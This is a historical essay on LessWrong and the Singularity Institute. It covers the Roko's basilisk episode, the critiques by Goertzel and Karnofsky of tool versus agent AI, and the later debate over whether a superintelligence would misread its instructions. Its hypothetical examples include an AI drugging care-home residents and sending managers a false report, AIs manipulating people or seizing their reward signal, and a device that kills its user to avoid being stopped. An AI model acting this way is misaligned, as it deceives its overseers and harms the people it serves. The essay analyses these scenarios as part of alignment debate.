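The replies to waitingforgodel contain some of the best evidence about how the idea affected people. At least four commenters wrote that they wished they had not read it, and two of them called it the only thing they knew that they would rather not know. One reported severe mental trauma. He had dismissed the post at first, and the trauma began when he heard about the ban and saw that others took the idea seriously. He attributed much of it to existing anxiety, depression and isolation. Other commenters had read the argument and found it merely silly.

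One commenter thought it extremely unlikely that an AI would really punish people, but he said the idea had visibly harmed some readers and that this harm alone might justify censorship. One reader's experience suggests that some of the harm came from the secrecy. If so, the ban was partly causing the harm it was meant to prevent.

RationalWiki's editors reported that distressed LessWrong readers emailed them for help because almost no other site discussed the basilisk. RationalWiki was critical of LessWrong, but its editors would have known what emails they received. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, about 9% of the people who answered the question said they had felt anxious about the basilisk, and another 12% said they had too, but that they worried about everything.

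Few members seem to have believed the argument, even though it distressed some of them. Gwern, who had tried to close SL4, thought that only a few took it very seriously. One of them was Michael Anissimov, the institute's former advocacy director, who wrote in 2013 that people were foolish not to take the idea seriously. According to LessWrong's account, outsiders who attributed the belief to the whole site had no evidence apart from the moderation, but the ban also kept members from explaining what they thought.

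The account of the nightmares shows how the story changed as people retold it. Roko wrote in his post that one person at the institute, whom he did not name, had been worried enough to have terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky quoted this sentence at the top of his reply. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* prints it as Yudkowsky's own words, so a second-hand report appears as a statement by the head of the site. Roko's claim may well be true, but nobody has confirmed it independently.

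### How the story spread

At first people called the deleted text "the Forbidden Post". A commenter had compared it to David Langford's science fiction story "BLIT" (1988), in which people die from seeing an image called a basilisk. In early 2011 another user coined the name "Roko's basilisk". A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a paragraph to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong, claiming that members "really do believe" in the danger. The paragraph grew into a separate article, which remained the main public source on the subject for years.

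In July 2014 the magazine *Slate* called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". That November the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned it, and Yudkowsky responded on Reddit with a long attack on RationalWiki. According to the LessWrong thread *Today's xkcd*, Reddit's moderators removed his comment for breaking a rule about being nice, and later restored it. By then somebody had posted a copy elsewhere. One commenter in the thread said Yudkowsky could hardly complain that people learned about the basilisk from RationalWiki when he had prevented them from discussing it on LessWrong.

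Accounts of Roko's post became less accurate as the audience grew. When the businessman Elon Musk and the musician Grimes bonded over a joke about the basilisk in 2018, The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* described an all-powerful AI that might punish us for eternity if we did not help create it. This version leaves out that Roko's AI was supposed to be benevolent and would spare people who had never heard of the problem.

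*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) is more careful. It notes that the argument rests on at least four premises almost unique to LessWrong, and that it is unclear how seriously members took it. People still use the story to discredit Yudkowsky's other views. The blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* calls the basilisk a belief "even more unhinged than it sounds" and points out that it came from the website of Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligence.

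Bostrom had observed in a paper on information hazards that the best response is often no response. If Roko's post had stayed up, full of private jargon and with a page of rebuttals underneath, it would probably have attracted few readers. LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015, after a little more than five years, and published an account of the affair.

### Growth, decline and relaunch

LessWrong kept growing after the deletion. It was busiest between 2011 and 2013, and at its peak had more than 15,000 page views a day. Many leading members stopped posting around 2013, and by 2015 activity was a fraction of what it had been. Activity was lowest in 2016 and 2017.

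LessWrong's history page attributes the decline largely to success elsewhere. Members who had met online now lived near one another in the San Francisco Bay Area and could talk in person. The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that grew out of the community, developed its training mostly offline. Yudkowsky's institute had attracted enough supporters for him to return to research, as he had planned from the beginning. Popular writers started their own blogs, where they didn't have to worry about whether a piece suited LessWrong.

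The LessWrong entry on the EA Forum, a site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, gives more weight to two writers. It says that around 2013 Yudkowsky turned mainly to fan fiction and Scott Alexander, one of the most popular contributors, began his blog *Slate Star Codex*. But Yudkowsky began publishing his Harry Potter novel in 2010, when the site was still growing, so the novel alone is a poor explanation. Alexander's departure fits the timing better. Some readers instead blamed repetition, because members had already said most of what they had to say, and dogmatism, because Yudkowsky seemed less and less willing to change his mind.

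These explanations are compatible. The Sequences were the site's first large body of good writing, and neither the voting system nor the shared habits could replace the people who wrote such posts. Karma was also a weak reason to stay for writers who could have an audience and full control of the comments on their own blogs.

A full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017 on new software. Yudkowsky published his book *Inadequate Equilibria* there chapter by chapter at the same time, which gave former readers a reason to return. Activity recovered and then held steady. In 2021 the team became Lightcone Infrastructure, which also ran other projects for the community.

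The new site gave established members more power. Votes from users with a lot of karma count for more, and any user can choose to cast a stronger vote. The extra weight for karma makes it harder for a crowd of new accounts to change what people see, but it also favours opinions that have been popular on the site. Writers with enough karma can set rules for the discussion under their own posts and delete comments there, so a critic may have to follow the writer's rules or publish a separate post. Since 2022, readers have been able to vote on whether they agree with a comment separately from whether they think it is worth reading, so they can mark an argument as wrong without making it less visible.

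## Goertzel and Karnofsky challenge the Singularity Institute

Between 2010 and 2012, a donor, a former director of research and a charity evaluator each publicly asked the Singularity Institute to justify itself. The institute's case was a long series of inferences spread over hundreds of essays and comments, and none of the three could find a version that an outsider could check.

### A donor asks for evidence

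In August 2010, a few weeks after Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post, the German LessWrong user XiXiDu (2010) published his doubts about the institute in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* He called its reasoning a castle in the air because its estimates were supported only by one another. No independent experts had reviewed the work, yet people were donating considerable sums. He wanted to see the formulas, variables and data behind the institute's probabilities. He wrote that if somebody claimed a particle collider had a 75% chance of destroying the world, he would ask where the number came from and what independent experts thought. He also wondered why Vinge, Hanson, Drexler and Minsky were not doing everything they could to warn people.

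Yudkowsky replied to XiXiDu point by point, but mostly told him what to read. He was busy preparing for the Singularity Summit and asked other members to find the links. He thought XiXiDu had not read enough to judge the arguments, and that scientists would not review such long arguments because they would gain no prestige from it. He wrote that an uncertain donor should take the good a charity would do if its claims were true, multiply it by the chance that they are, and give to the charity with the highest result per dollar. This is reasonable advice for someone who can estimate that chance, but XiXiDu's complaint was that he couldn't.

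Yudkowsky also argued that the institute's main claims were "antipredictions", which sound bold but only deny something improbable. Artificial minds could run at an enormous range of speeds, so it would be a coincidence if they ran at human speed. Most possible minds would not care about people, so an AI probably wouldn't unless somebody made it care. He thought the long arguments were needed only to answer objections. A reader asked whether each step was certain enough for the conclusion to be probable once the probabilities were multiplied together.

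Antipredictions are also weak because engineers build minds for a purpose, test them and discard the ones that fail, rather than picking them at random. The share of possible minds that would be unfriendly is therefore weak evidence about the minds people will build, unless testing cannot detect the unfriendly ones. Yudkowsky believed testing could not detect them, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

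Some readers did offer evidence. One pointed out that the chess program Rybka had a rating of 3265, while Garry Kasparov had peaked at 2851. Under the rating formula, the program's expected share of the points against Kasparov at his best would be

1 / (1 + 10^(−414/400)) ≈ 0.92

Another reader answered that machines had beaten people at arithmetic since the 1950s, and that researchers had wrongly taken success at easy problems as a sign of progress on hard ones. A third described compilers, programs that translate code into a form computers can run. A compiler can recompile itself to run faster and use the time it saves to search for more improvements, but the gains soon run out. These examples show that machines can far exceed people at one task and that a program can improve itself without an intelligence explosion, but they don't show what a machine with general intelligence would do.

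Readers also reported what some experts believed. Hanson still thought a sudden takeover by one small group's AI very unlikely, but he put the total existential risk from AI at between 1% and 50%. According to a comment under *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, the philosopher David Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100. According to the same comment, he would probably have kept quiet for some time because of the stigma around the subject if he had not been invited to a Singularity Summit. The experts' silence was therefore weaker evidence against the institute than XiXiDu supposed. But a person could also take the risk seriously without accepting the institute's forecast, as Hanson did.

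Yudkowsky had assumed that XiXiDu wanted an excuse not to help. When he learned that XiXiDu was a donor, he apologised and told him to mention it next time. The apology was gracious, but the questions would have been just as good from a non-donor, and non-donors were the people the institute still had to convince. Several members complained that the post was poorly argued and that others upvoted it only because it opposed the majority. One member replied that many people shared the doubts but kept quiet for fear of ridicule, and that the tone of the responses had justified that fear. The post received more than 600 comments. By January 2011 XiXiDu considered it outdated and thought he could do much better.

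### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

That autumn Goertzel posted about his AI project, OpenCog, which the institute had helped to fund in 2008. Several of the institute's admirers told him they hoped he would fail, and one wrote that building a general AI without being certain it was safe amounted to "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel responded in October 2010 with an essay, available from the think tank IEET, about what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds an advanced general AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race.

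He had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for this, so he put one together from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with only roughly human values could quickly lose all respect for them.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
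4. Unless the AI's design is provably friendly, a hard takeoff will very probably produce a machine that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense if the premises were true. He found the first premise plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring some sympathy for other minds. He rejected the idea that values are fragile, because human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a gradual rise to an obviously human level of intelligence. He had no strong opinion about what would happen after that, and expected experiments with early systems to make it clearer.

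Goertzel's main complaint was that the institute had shown a disaster to be possible, not likely. If a hard takeoff had a 50% chance of happening and, if it happened, a 50% chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction by this route would be 25%. That is well short of "highly likely", but still an excellent reason to stop building the machine. Goertzel offered no figures of his own, so his argument weakens the institute's claim that disaster is highly likely more than its case for caution.

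He also doubted that anyone could prove a real AI safe. A mathematical proof applies to a physical computer only if current physics is correct, and physicists sometimes revise it. He considered "safety" too vague to turn into a precise goal, and suspected that any general intelligence with realistic computing power would be partly unpredictable. He thought his own design, GOLEM, came closer to provable safety than anything the institute had published, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical.

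These are good reasons to doubt that proof is achievable, but being unable to prove anything about an AI does not make it safer. If the institute was right about the danger and Goertzel was right about proofs, the sensible conclusion would be not to build such an AI. Yudkowsky now holds roughly this position. Goertzel considered it unrealistic, because people would not voluntarily stop technological progress, and harmful, because advanced AI could cure diseases. He summed up his reply to the Holocaust remark as "You don't have to kill my grandma to avoid the Holocaust!"

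Goertzel proposed that developers build artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video game characters, study their ethics as well as their abilities, and work out a theory from the results. People could then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. He worried more about malicious people misusing these early systems than about a sudden takeoff.

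A LessWrong reader answered that if a takeoff makes an AI's goals permanent, its builders must understand those goals precisely beforehand. Anyone trying to do this, the reader argued, is working on Friendly AI, whatever they call it. Goertzel's plan might give builders that understanding in time, but only if the early systems are too weak to take off but still behave much like their stronger successors. Yudkowsky had argued against Hibbard that an AI could seem to work well until it was powerful enough to replace people.

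Readers also questioned Goertzel's claim that Bostrom, like Hanson and Kurzweil, rejected the Scary Idea. Bostrom had urged caution, but that didn't show whether he thought disaster was likely. He later became an awkward ally for Goertzel. *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), an article named after Bostrom's book, described him as wanting heavy regulation of advanced AI and perhaps a small group of government-approved researchers.

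Muehlhauser, the institute's new director, continued the discussion with Goertzel. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) began with points on which they agreed, including that technology could prevent involuntary death and that humanity was on a risky course.

### Karnofsky's objections

Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. In a June blog post, GiveWell (2010) said that the institute did not look like a strong opportunity to do good, but that Karnofsky planned to attend that year's Singularity Summit and was willing to change his mind. He then debated the matter with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. In the transcript from GiveWell (2011), Tallinn hoped for research on "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly, and admitted that nobody knew when they would be needed. Karnofsky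 compared such work to designing Facebook before the internet existed.

Karnofsky published his full assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on LessWrong in May 2012. He agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause but declined to recommend the institute. He argued that its work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would probably increase the danger (Karnofsky, 2012).

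Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had designed an AI with a "Friendly" goal and a formal argument for its safety, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. If the institute then switched the AI on and let it reshape the world, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this one would allow no trial run. He quoted Wei Dai's observation that cryptographers still publish wrong security proofs after decades of practice, sometimes because they have defined "secure" wrongly. Karnofsky added that the AI's picture of the world might also contain a flaw that appeared only after it had changed its surroundings.

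Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each for distance and traffic, and displays the best. The user can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive the car. Both kinds of program work out which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have, but a tool reports that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, and leaves the decision to a person.

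The institute had considered AIs that only answer questions, but it pictured them as agents locked in a box, with goals of their own and a reason to trick their keepers. Karnofsky's tool could still misunderstand a question, but it would have no goals and so no reason to deceive anyone. He thought nearly all existing software worked this way, and that a superintelligent tool could help people solve the problem of friendliness so effectively that earlier theories would become useless.

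Karnofsky responded to several objections to his argument that AI could be built as a tool rather than an agent. He wrote that a tool that needed more data could work with what it had and recommend collecting more. If a tool improved its own code, programmers could make it stop after a set number of rounds. To the objection that teams racing for power would build agents anyway, he replied that builders that reckless would not slow down to apply a theory of friendliness, so the world would need security measures to stop them.

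Finally, Karnofsky objected that the institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump to general AI. If specialised tools kept improving first, they might change the world so much that present theories no longer applied. He thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He had no precise argument for either of his figures, and said so about the first.

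### Why a tool might still be dangerous

Yudkowsky wrote a separate reply about tool AI, which Muehlhauser (2012) summarised in July in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. Yudkowsky argued that a tool and an agent look different from outside but need much the same machinery inside. Both, he said, need an accurate model of the world and a way to pick out the people in it whose wishes matter. He thought builders of either kind would need experts who could read the mathematics of a design and notice, for instance, that the AI would seize control of its own reward signal, and that the institute existed to train and employ such experts.

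A plan can also be dangerous when a person carries it out. Suppose a government uses a tool to find the best way to end a famine, and the tool ranks millions of plans by the number of people fed. The top plan may sacrifice anything the score leaves out, just as an AI with an incomplete list of human values would. A driver can easily spot a route that goes through a lake, but few officials could find the harmful step in a plan with ten thousand parts, especially if they used the tool because they couldn't devise a plan themselves. Karnofsky's safeguard therefore works best for problems people already understand.

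Commenters on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* raised a related problem with machines built to make accurate predictions. If an AI announces that a bank will fail, frightened customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. An AI that chooses its answers for accuracy might therefore favour predictions that come true because it made them. Another reader replied that if the machine's whole goal is to answer the current question, it has no reason to influence later ones. That removes one motive for manipulation, but a single answer can still bring about what it predicts.

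When a reader suggested that the institute try to prove that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent, Yudkowsky, one of Karnofsky's critics, replied that he did not believe the claim. He accepted that there might be some difference in safety, but thought that most designs would be lethal whether they were called tools or agents.

A system administrator raised the most practical objection. Whenever he wrote a program that reliably answered a question, he then let it act with as little human input as possible, because checking its answers took time. He had learned to do this without causing damage only through long experience and many mistakes. Competition also pushes people to remove human input, since a program that advises a human stock trader will lose to one that trades within milliseconds. Muehlhauser made the same point about AI projects, arguing that the first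 six teams might build only tools, but the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that tools alone will keep people safe. Muehlhauser acknowledged that Karnofsky had not claimed they would, and that he had proposed tools partly as a way to develop safe agents. Muehlhauser also had no good answer to Karnofsky's point about reckless builders, who could ignore the institute's theory as easily as the advice to build a tool. Hibbard had wanted governments to deal with such people.

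Muehlhauser also denied that the institute's case depended on a sudden jump. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks because people can copy and modify them easily, and that machines would not necessarily do what people like. Research could improve the odds of a good outcome, and some of it might take decades. Even without an intelligence explosion, the change could be abrupt if computers became powerful enough before anyone wrote the right software, because people could then make billions of copies of the first general AI. This argument requires much weaker assumptions than the Scary Idea, but it also gives readers less reason to fund one small institute.

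Yudkowsky said nobody had addressed tool AI before because every critic had a different solution that seemed obvious to them. Kurzweil wanted to merge people with machines, Goertzel and Hibbard had their own proposals, and the leading AI textbook discussed the risk for three and a half pages without mentioning tools. This explains why the institute had not prepared a reply to Karnofsky, but it did not help a donor who needed one.

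### Doubts about the institute's competence

Karnofsky also doubted that the institute could do what it promised. It had few impressive endorsements, and he suspected that its two best-known supporters, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, disagreed with its central claims. It published little research per person. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of its $541,080 budget that year, and he had found no satisfactory public explanation.

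Karnofsky was particularly sceptical of the Singularity Institute's belief that its staff and supporters were unusually rational. He had enjoyed the Sequences and agreed with most of them, but he compared them to good essays about basketball, which do not show that their author can play. He wanted achievements that outsiders could recognise, such as a successful business or a major prize. Muehlhauser replied that rationality predicts success only weakly, since money, intelligence and hard work matter too. If so, outsiders have few ways to test the institute's claim to unusual rationality. Muehlhauser also admitted that the staff had often overestimated their own rationality.

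Muehlhauser had read a draft of the criticism and conceded much of it before publication. When he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisers, most of them said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He recommended a beginner's guide to running non-profits and said the institute had tried every method "except the method of trying". Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either.

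These admissions led one commenter to worry that if the institute had ignored basic books on management, it might also be ignoring basic knowledge when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Another had seen the same pattern at several charities, including two attempts to found a British branch of the Wikimedia movement, and thought that amateur organisations commonly took years to become professional. Bad bookkeeping is weak evidence about a theory of AI, but it was very relevant to Karnofsky's decision about whether to trust the institute with money.

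### Votes, censorship and reform

LessWrong's members welcomed the criticism. Many commenters praised the tone and care of Karnofsky's post, which reached 323 points, against 71 for Muehlhauser's reply. One wanted the institute to hire him. This is good evidence that the voting system did not bury every attack on Yudkowsky's work. But Karnofsky had advantages that few critics shared. He held a respected position, had read most of the Sequences, and could influence donations.

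That spring Loosemore, whom Yudkowsky had expelled from SL4, complained on Facebook that all his comments in a LessWrong thread about consciousness had gone into the trash within a day. Muehlhauser answered that readers had voted the comments down until the software collapsed them, and that nobody had removed them. Loosemore compared this to a legislature whose members shout until nobody can hear the speaker. The comparison is too strong, because anyone could still open the comments with a click. But fewer people would do so, and most of the voters already liked the site.

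Some reforms had started before Karnofsky's post. The institute had consolidated its bank accounts so that several people could check them, and had a strategic plan and monthly progress reports. In 2012 it won court judgments requiring two former employees to repay the stolen money, though by July it had recovered only several thousand dollars. Muehlhauser said the institute had concentrated on building a movement because it lacked the people and the few million dollars a year that a serious research team would need.

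The institute then moved towards research. When Karnofsky met its leaders in October 2013, Yudkowsky's next task was to describe open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Other staff organised workshops for mathematicians, and Paul Christiano was developing a result from one held in November 2012. A LessWrong member who had written a critique in 2010 added a note in February 2014 saying that the critique no longer applied. Not all the reforms can be credited to the critics, because Muehlhauser had been working on them since he arrived in September 2011.

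### Karnofsky changes his mind

GiveWell's programme for less conventional causes became Open Philanthropy, a separate grant-maker that Karnofsky led. In 2016 he announced that he now considered the risks of advanced AI much more important than he once had, and Open Philanthropy made them a priority. That year, despite strong reservations about the institute's research, it gave the institute $500,000, nearly as much as the institute's entire budget for 2009. In 2017 it awarded $3.75 million over three years, partly because one of the institute's mathematical papers had greatly impressed an outside expert in machine learning. It added about $2.7 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, bringing the total to about $14.6 million.

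Karnofsky had therefore changed his mind about the problem more than about the institute's solution. In 2012 he had already called the cause promising and said he might raise money for the institute if it improved or produced better arguments. The reservations attached to the first grant show he had not simply accepted Yudkowsky's theory.

### When tools became agents

AI companies now sell agents that write and run programs, use websites and work for long periods without instructions. Their design supports part of Karnofsky's argument, because calculation and action are separate steps, as he expected. A language model by itself produces only text, which a person can read and ignore, so it can serve as a tool. To make an agent, a programmer adds software that treats some of the text as commands, carries them out and feeds the results back to the model.

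But the separation is easy to undo, and the system administrator correctly predicted what people would do with it. An agent that asks permission before each command is still close to a tool. Once its suggestions have been good a hundred times, its user has good reason to stop reading them. Karnofsky had similarly proposed that people skip parts of the review after seeing that the system worked as intended. He pictured them doing this carefully, one area at a time, whereas companies have a commercial reason to hurry.

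Developers also train models on long tasks and reward them for finishing. A model trained this way may learn to get around obstacles, including a person's objections, and that tendency is in the model itself as well as in the software around it. Without access to a computer, the model could act only through the people who read its output, but it still would not be a tool like Google Maps. Karnofsky also expected a tool to show how it had scored its options. A language model can write a plausible explanation of its answer, but nobody can yet reliably check that the explanation matches the calculation that produced the answer.

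## Would a superintelligence misread its instructions?

In 2012, Richard Loosemore resumed the argument with the institute that his expulsion from SL4 had cut short. The psychologist Gary Marcus had written in the *New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer ordered to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. Loosemore replied in an essay for IEET that no such machine could exist, and he called the belief in it the fallacy of dumb superintelligence.

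### The maverick nanny

Loosemore argued that a machine unable to tell human pleasure from a compulsory dopamine drip would also fail to grasp most other subtle facts, including how to aim a weapon at its enemies, and so would never have become powerful.

Loosemore later complained that readers had taken this to mean that an AI too dumb to understand "be friendly" is too dumb to be dangerous. That is a fair reading of what he wrote, but he said his real point was about consistency. The scenario needs a machine that carries on with the drip while everyone on Earth tells it that this will not make them happy, yet outwits them all when they try to switch it off. Loosemore thought that anyone who believed a machine could be both this stupid and this clever had to explain how that could happen.

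Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, thought the mistake came from the institute's writers picturing a "canonical logical AI", which stores its knowledge as explicit statements, reasons from them by fixed rules and picks whatever action scores highest on a measure of utility. He preferred a design he called swarm relaxation, in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. Most of the elements mean nothing on their own, and the goals are spread through the same network as the knowledge, so one badly written line cannot ruin everything. Among working systems at or near human level, he counted no logical AIs and about seven billion swarm systems, namely people.

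He also accused the institute of a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He argued that any superintelligence would know that its abstract concepts were vague, its probabilities contained errors and some of its calculations had been cut short to save time. Its programmers could therefore tell it that the drip plan came from a design error. The scenario works only if the machine replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore thought a machine that knew it was fallible could not say this without contradicting itself. He predicted that even a badly designed logical AI would notice the contradiction and rebuild itself as a swarm system.

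Loosemore cited Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) as evidence that people at the institute held this doctrine. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* imagines a "Golem Genie" that has immense power and follows rules completely literally. IEET published a version of Loosemore's paper for general readers that July.

### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

Rob Bensinger, who later regularly defended the institute, had answered the 2012 essay in a September 2013 LessWrong post, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", whose title became a slogan. He argued that a superintelligence might understand its makers' wishes better than they did and still choose its actions by some other standard. It would plan around their horror at the drip rather than be stopped by it.

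Bensinger's main argument was that programmers must write the goals of a "seed AI", an early version that goes on to improve itself, before there is a superintelligence to ask for help. The seed may not be intelligent enough to understand an order such as "do what we mean", so the programmers must spell the order out in code, and they will probably get some of it wrong. The later, wiser AI will see the mistake but have no reason to correct it, because it judges every possible change to itself by the goal it already has. Anyone who found code that made an AI care about its makers' real intentions, Bensinger wrote, would have solved the problem of Friendly AI rather than avoided it.

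He also thought that teaching an AI to understand an instruction such as "be friendly" might be as hard as programming friendliness directly. To follow a request properly, an AI has to know what the speaker is trying to achieve and what they would hate to see happen along the way. He expected an AI to become skilled before it had good values, because a bad programmer soon learns from failures, but no comparable feedback corrects a bad answer to a moral question.

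### An AI in charge of a care home

Suppose a company asks an AI to keep the residents of a care home happy. The company's engineers turn this goal into a score from 0 to 10, based on readings from a mood sensor. The AI can also accurately predict what the managers would say about any plan.

| Plan | Predicted mood score | What the managers would say | Score with 5 extra points for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
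| Better food and more visits | 7 | "Yes, that's what we meant" | 12 |
| A euphoric drug for every resident | 10 | "No, stop" | 10 |
| The same drug and a false report to the managers | 10 | "Yes", because they believe the report | 15 |

An AI that chooses by mood score alone will drug the residents. It correctly predicts that the managers would say no, so it has not misread anything, but that prediction plays no part in its choice. This is Bensinger's distinction between understanding a goal and having it.

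The engineers could connect the two by adding five points for the managers' approval. Better food then beats the drug by 12 to 10, but the drug with a false report beats both. Yudkowsky had raised this objection in 2011. He thought it was an extremely good idea to include code that checks an AI's goals against its programmers' intentions, but he warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that has to ask before it acts would rewire them before asking.

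His question is a good one because it makes approval a condition for starting a plan instead of a source of points. Under that rule the AI could not send the false report either, since sending it would be part of an unapproved plan. The engineers would still have to define when a plan starts and what counts as honest approval, because a report can mislead without containing a false sentence. Some of the original difficulty remains, though it looks smaller than that of defining happiness.

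Loosemore's charge of contradiction fails in this example. An AI that knows it makes mistakes has reason to check whether the drug will raise the mood score to 10. The managers' protest is evidence of what they meant, not of what the drug will do, and what they meant matters to the AI only if its goal refers to it.

His argument about design is stronger. Suppose the AI has no single score and is instead trained to follow forty constraints, such as that residents may refuse treatment and that their families should still recognise them. The drug violates thirty of these. If the training failed to teach ten of the thirty, the other twenty would still count against the drug, and the AI would choose better food instead. A system like this can tolerate mistakes that would make a system with one formula fail. It is less safe if the AI searches through a huge number of plans, because it may find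 one that violates only the constraints it never learned. A fault in the training could also weaken all forty at once. Bensinger wrote as though the goal would be a separate piece of code, so his essay hardly applies to machines in which goals and knowledge are mixed together.

Loosemore's seven billion examples are not very reassuring, however. A swindler knows exactly what his victim wants, and some swindlers are highly intelligent.

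### Two meanings of "sincerely"

The discussion under Bensinger's post soon became personal. Loosemore protested that everybody was attacking an argument he had never made, and that readers were downvoting his comments until they were hidden, in a thread about his own essay. Yudkowsky warned the others that Loosemore was "a known permanent idiot". Loosemore asked whether Yudkowsky would like to discuss that remark with him or with his attorney. One reader, who thought Loosemore was wrong about much of the AI, told Yudkowsky that both men were letting an old quarrel cloud their judgement.

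A more useful exchange began when another reader suggested that an AI that seemed to aim for X had been aiming for Z all along. Its behaviour would then look mad to its makers but would be coherent. Loosemore answered that this changed the story. He had been discussing the version Muehlhauser told on the radio, in which the AI sincerely believes that the drip is making people happy.

The two sides used "sincerely" in different senses. If the AI's goal is happiness as people understand it, the drip is a factual error, and Loosemore was right that a superintelligence would be unlikely to make it. But if the AI is faithfully following a formula that its programmers labelled "happiness", the drip is not an error by the only standard the AI applies. The institute's argument depended on this second sense, although Muehlhauser told the story in a way that suggested the first.

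The remaining question, which nobody could test in 2013, was whether machines would learn to understand human intentions while people could still retrain them. If so, engineers could use that understanding to shape the machines' goals. If only a superintelligence ever understood people that well, it would be too late to do this.

### Barnett's challenge

Ten years later, anyone could ask GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, whether drugging the residents of a care home was a good way to make them happy. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also revived the phrase "dumb superintelligence" in a public debate on AI risk. She was responding to the example of an AI that is asked to fix climate change and eliminates people to stop their emissions. She thought a machine that surpassed people in every respect would understand why they had made the request. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*,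 a LessWrong post of October 2023, identified this intuition as a central reason why well-informed people disagree about the danger.

That month Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, asked whether the institute's writers should now think alignment easier than they once had. Matthew Barnett separated three things that people tended to run together:

- Understanding: the AI knows what people value.
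- Specification: people have something they can consult that tells them how good or bad an outcome is.
- Motivation: the AI tries to bring about the good outcomes.

An AI could understand human values without giving people a specification of them, because it might lie or say nothing. GPT-4 answered moral questions openly and, in Barnett's view, nearly as well as an average person. He thought engineers could soon use a model like it as an adequate measure of human values. He argued that the institute had described both specification and motivation as hard, and that specification was turning out to be easier than the institute had said. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

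Yudkowsky replied that if anyone had asked him years earlier whether a superintelligence would be good at predicting human text, he would have said yes. He cared about the difference between what an AI can predict and what it prefers. Bensinger called it a "weirdly common misunderstanding" that the institute's case had depended on AIs being bad at language. He argued that if its staff had ever believed this, somebody should be able to find a text in which they said so. He conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 does before it could match people at science.

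Much of this answered a claim Barnett had not made. He added a notice at the top of his post asking readers to remember, above all, that he was not accusing the institute of predicting that a superintelligence would fail to understand what people want.

### What the early texts say

The most disputed text was Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). It describes an "Outcome Pump", a device that resets time until the future matches whatever its user has specified. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be further from its centre, and the device throws her out of the building. The device also has a button for the user to press if he regrets a wish. It avoids futures in which he presses the button, and a burning beam kills him before he can reach it.

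The pump has no mind, so the story can't be a prediction that a superintelligence will fail to understand people. According to a reviewer of Barnett's post, Yudkowsky later told readers that the story was only about how much information a description of human values must contain. GPT-4 doesn't refute that claim, because it needed an enormous amount of human writing to learn what it knows. But in 2007 the story also gave readers the impression that nobody could get all that information into a machine safely, and Barnett was right to question that.

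Yudkowsky was more explicit in "Magical Categories" (2008), where he wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", because no training data that people could give a young AI would fully mark out a category such as "good". This is very close to the view that Barnett attributed to him. But the other side could have quoted his comments under the same post. There he said that an unfriendly AI would form highly accurate models of how people reason about morality, because it would need such models to manipulate them, but would have no reason to work out what people would approve of if they knew all the facts.

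Later writings from the institute show the same mixture. Muehlhauser and Helm recommended ideal preference theories of value, which start from what people would want under better conditions, and cited evidence from psychology and neuroscience to support their claim that values are hard to specify. Nate Soares, another leading figure at the institute, wrote in 2016 that it would be "no easy task" to extract preferences safely from a model of a human. In a 2017 talk he used the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI, and the first difficulty he gave was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.

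On the other side, the institute's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, warned that an AI's builders must make it pursue the intended goals as well as work them out. As an analogy, the agenda noted that people do not give up contraceptives when they learn that sex evolved for reproduction. But the same passage called it implausible, perhaps impossible, to write out people's full intentions for a machine, and suggested that AIs could learn them from data, as they learn to recognise cats.

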